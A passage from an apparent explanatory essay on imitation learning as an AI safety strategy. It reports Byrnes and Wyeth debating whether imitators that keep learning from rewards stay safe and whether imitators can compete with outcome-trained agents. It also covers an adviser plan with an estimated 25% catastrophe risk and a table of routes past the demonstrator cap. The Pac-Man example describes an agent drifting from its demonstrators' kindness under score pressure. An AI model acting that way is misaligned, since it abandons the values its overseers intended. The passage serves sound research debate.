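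Byrnes answered that an imitator that also learns in some other way is no longer a pure imitator, so the safety argument would not cover it. For example, a Pac-Man program that learned from people who are kind to the ghosts, then kept learning from its score, would soon stop being kind. Wyeth replied that he would not add another aim. He wants better algorithms that keep imitating people for longer, including how people learn, and sees no reason in principle why that is impossible.

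Wyeth also argued that an AI becomes dangerous only when it can cope with situations unlike its training, and that imitators should gain this ability at about the same time as other systems. Byrnes disagreed, arguing that if nobody had ever played Go, there would be nothing to imitate, but a program like AlphaZero could still master the game. Wyeth may be right that faithful long-term imitation is possible, but his argument does not show that a safe imitator would arrive before or soon after its rivals, as it must to be competitive.

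In a later exchange, Byrnes asked why Wyeth needed advisers at all. If developers could copy the way a person learns, they could run a million copies at 100 times human speed on AI safety, producing a hundred million person-years of work every year. Wyeth replied that each copy would accumulate a thousand years of experience in ten years, and that it is unclear how to imitate a person over that span because nobody has lived that long. He said shorter runs would be powerful but expensive compared with easier ways of getting the same work done. He also wanted a way to exceed human thinking in quality, not just speed.

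Wyeth originally estimated about a 25% chance of catastrophic failure even if everyone carried out the plan correctly. He now doubts that the plan works as it stands. The rules depend on knowing what the adviser can't compute, and a language model may have done much of the relevant computation during training.

### Tasks on which imitation could compete

The ways past the demonstrator cap help with different kinds of work:

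| Route | Where it narrows the gap most | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Removing random errors | Long, routine tasks in which people slip | Mistakes that most people make |
| Skill selection | Questions that some specialist can answer | Questions that nobody can answer |
| Combining knowledge | Problems that need facts from several fields | Ideas missing from every field |
| Many fast copies | Work that divides into independent parts | Steps that have to follow one another |
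| Amplification | Tasks that people could finish with far more time | Steps that nobody would understand |
| Approval | Work that is easier to judge than to do | The judge's own understanding |

Inferring the demonstrators' goal could narrow the gap further, but the agent then has to practise, which makes it more like an outcome-trained agent, with some of the same risks.

When a computer can check the answers, as with formal proofs and much software, an imitator can make many attempts and keep one that passes. In an example with invented figures, Byrnes supposes that a model trained only to predict text would need 1,000 attempts on average to find a correct proof, while the fully trained model would need 3.3. That 300-fold difference is far greater than the slowdowns Christiano and Yudkowsky were willing to consider. If the imitator succeeded 30% of the time and the fully trained model 90%,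 the imitator would need only three times as many attempts. Checking therefore makes imitators competitive on problems they already solve fairly often. On the hardest problems, reinforcement learning can outperform imitation by using the same checker's results as its training signal.

Imitation-based agents should trail outcome-trained agents by less where results arrive slowly. A city's thirty-year housing plan produces one result in thirty years, far too little to train an agent by present methods. An AI developer could instead combine the judgment of many planners, or let simulated planners work on the problem for much longer than real ones can. Byrnes would not expect that advantage to last. People can learn from rare successes and carry out some plans, such as the moon landing, correctly the first time, and he expects future reinforcement learning systems to do the same.
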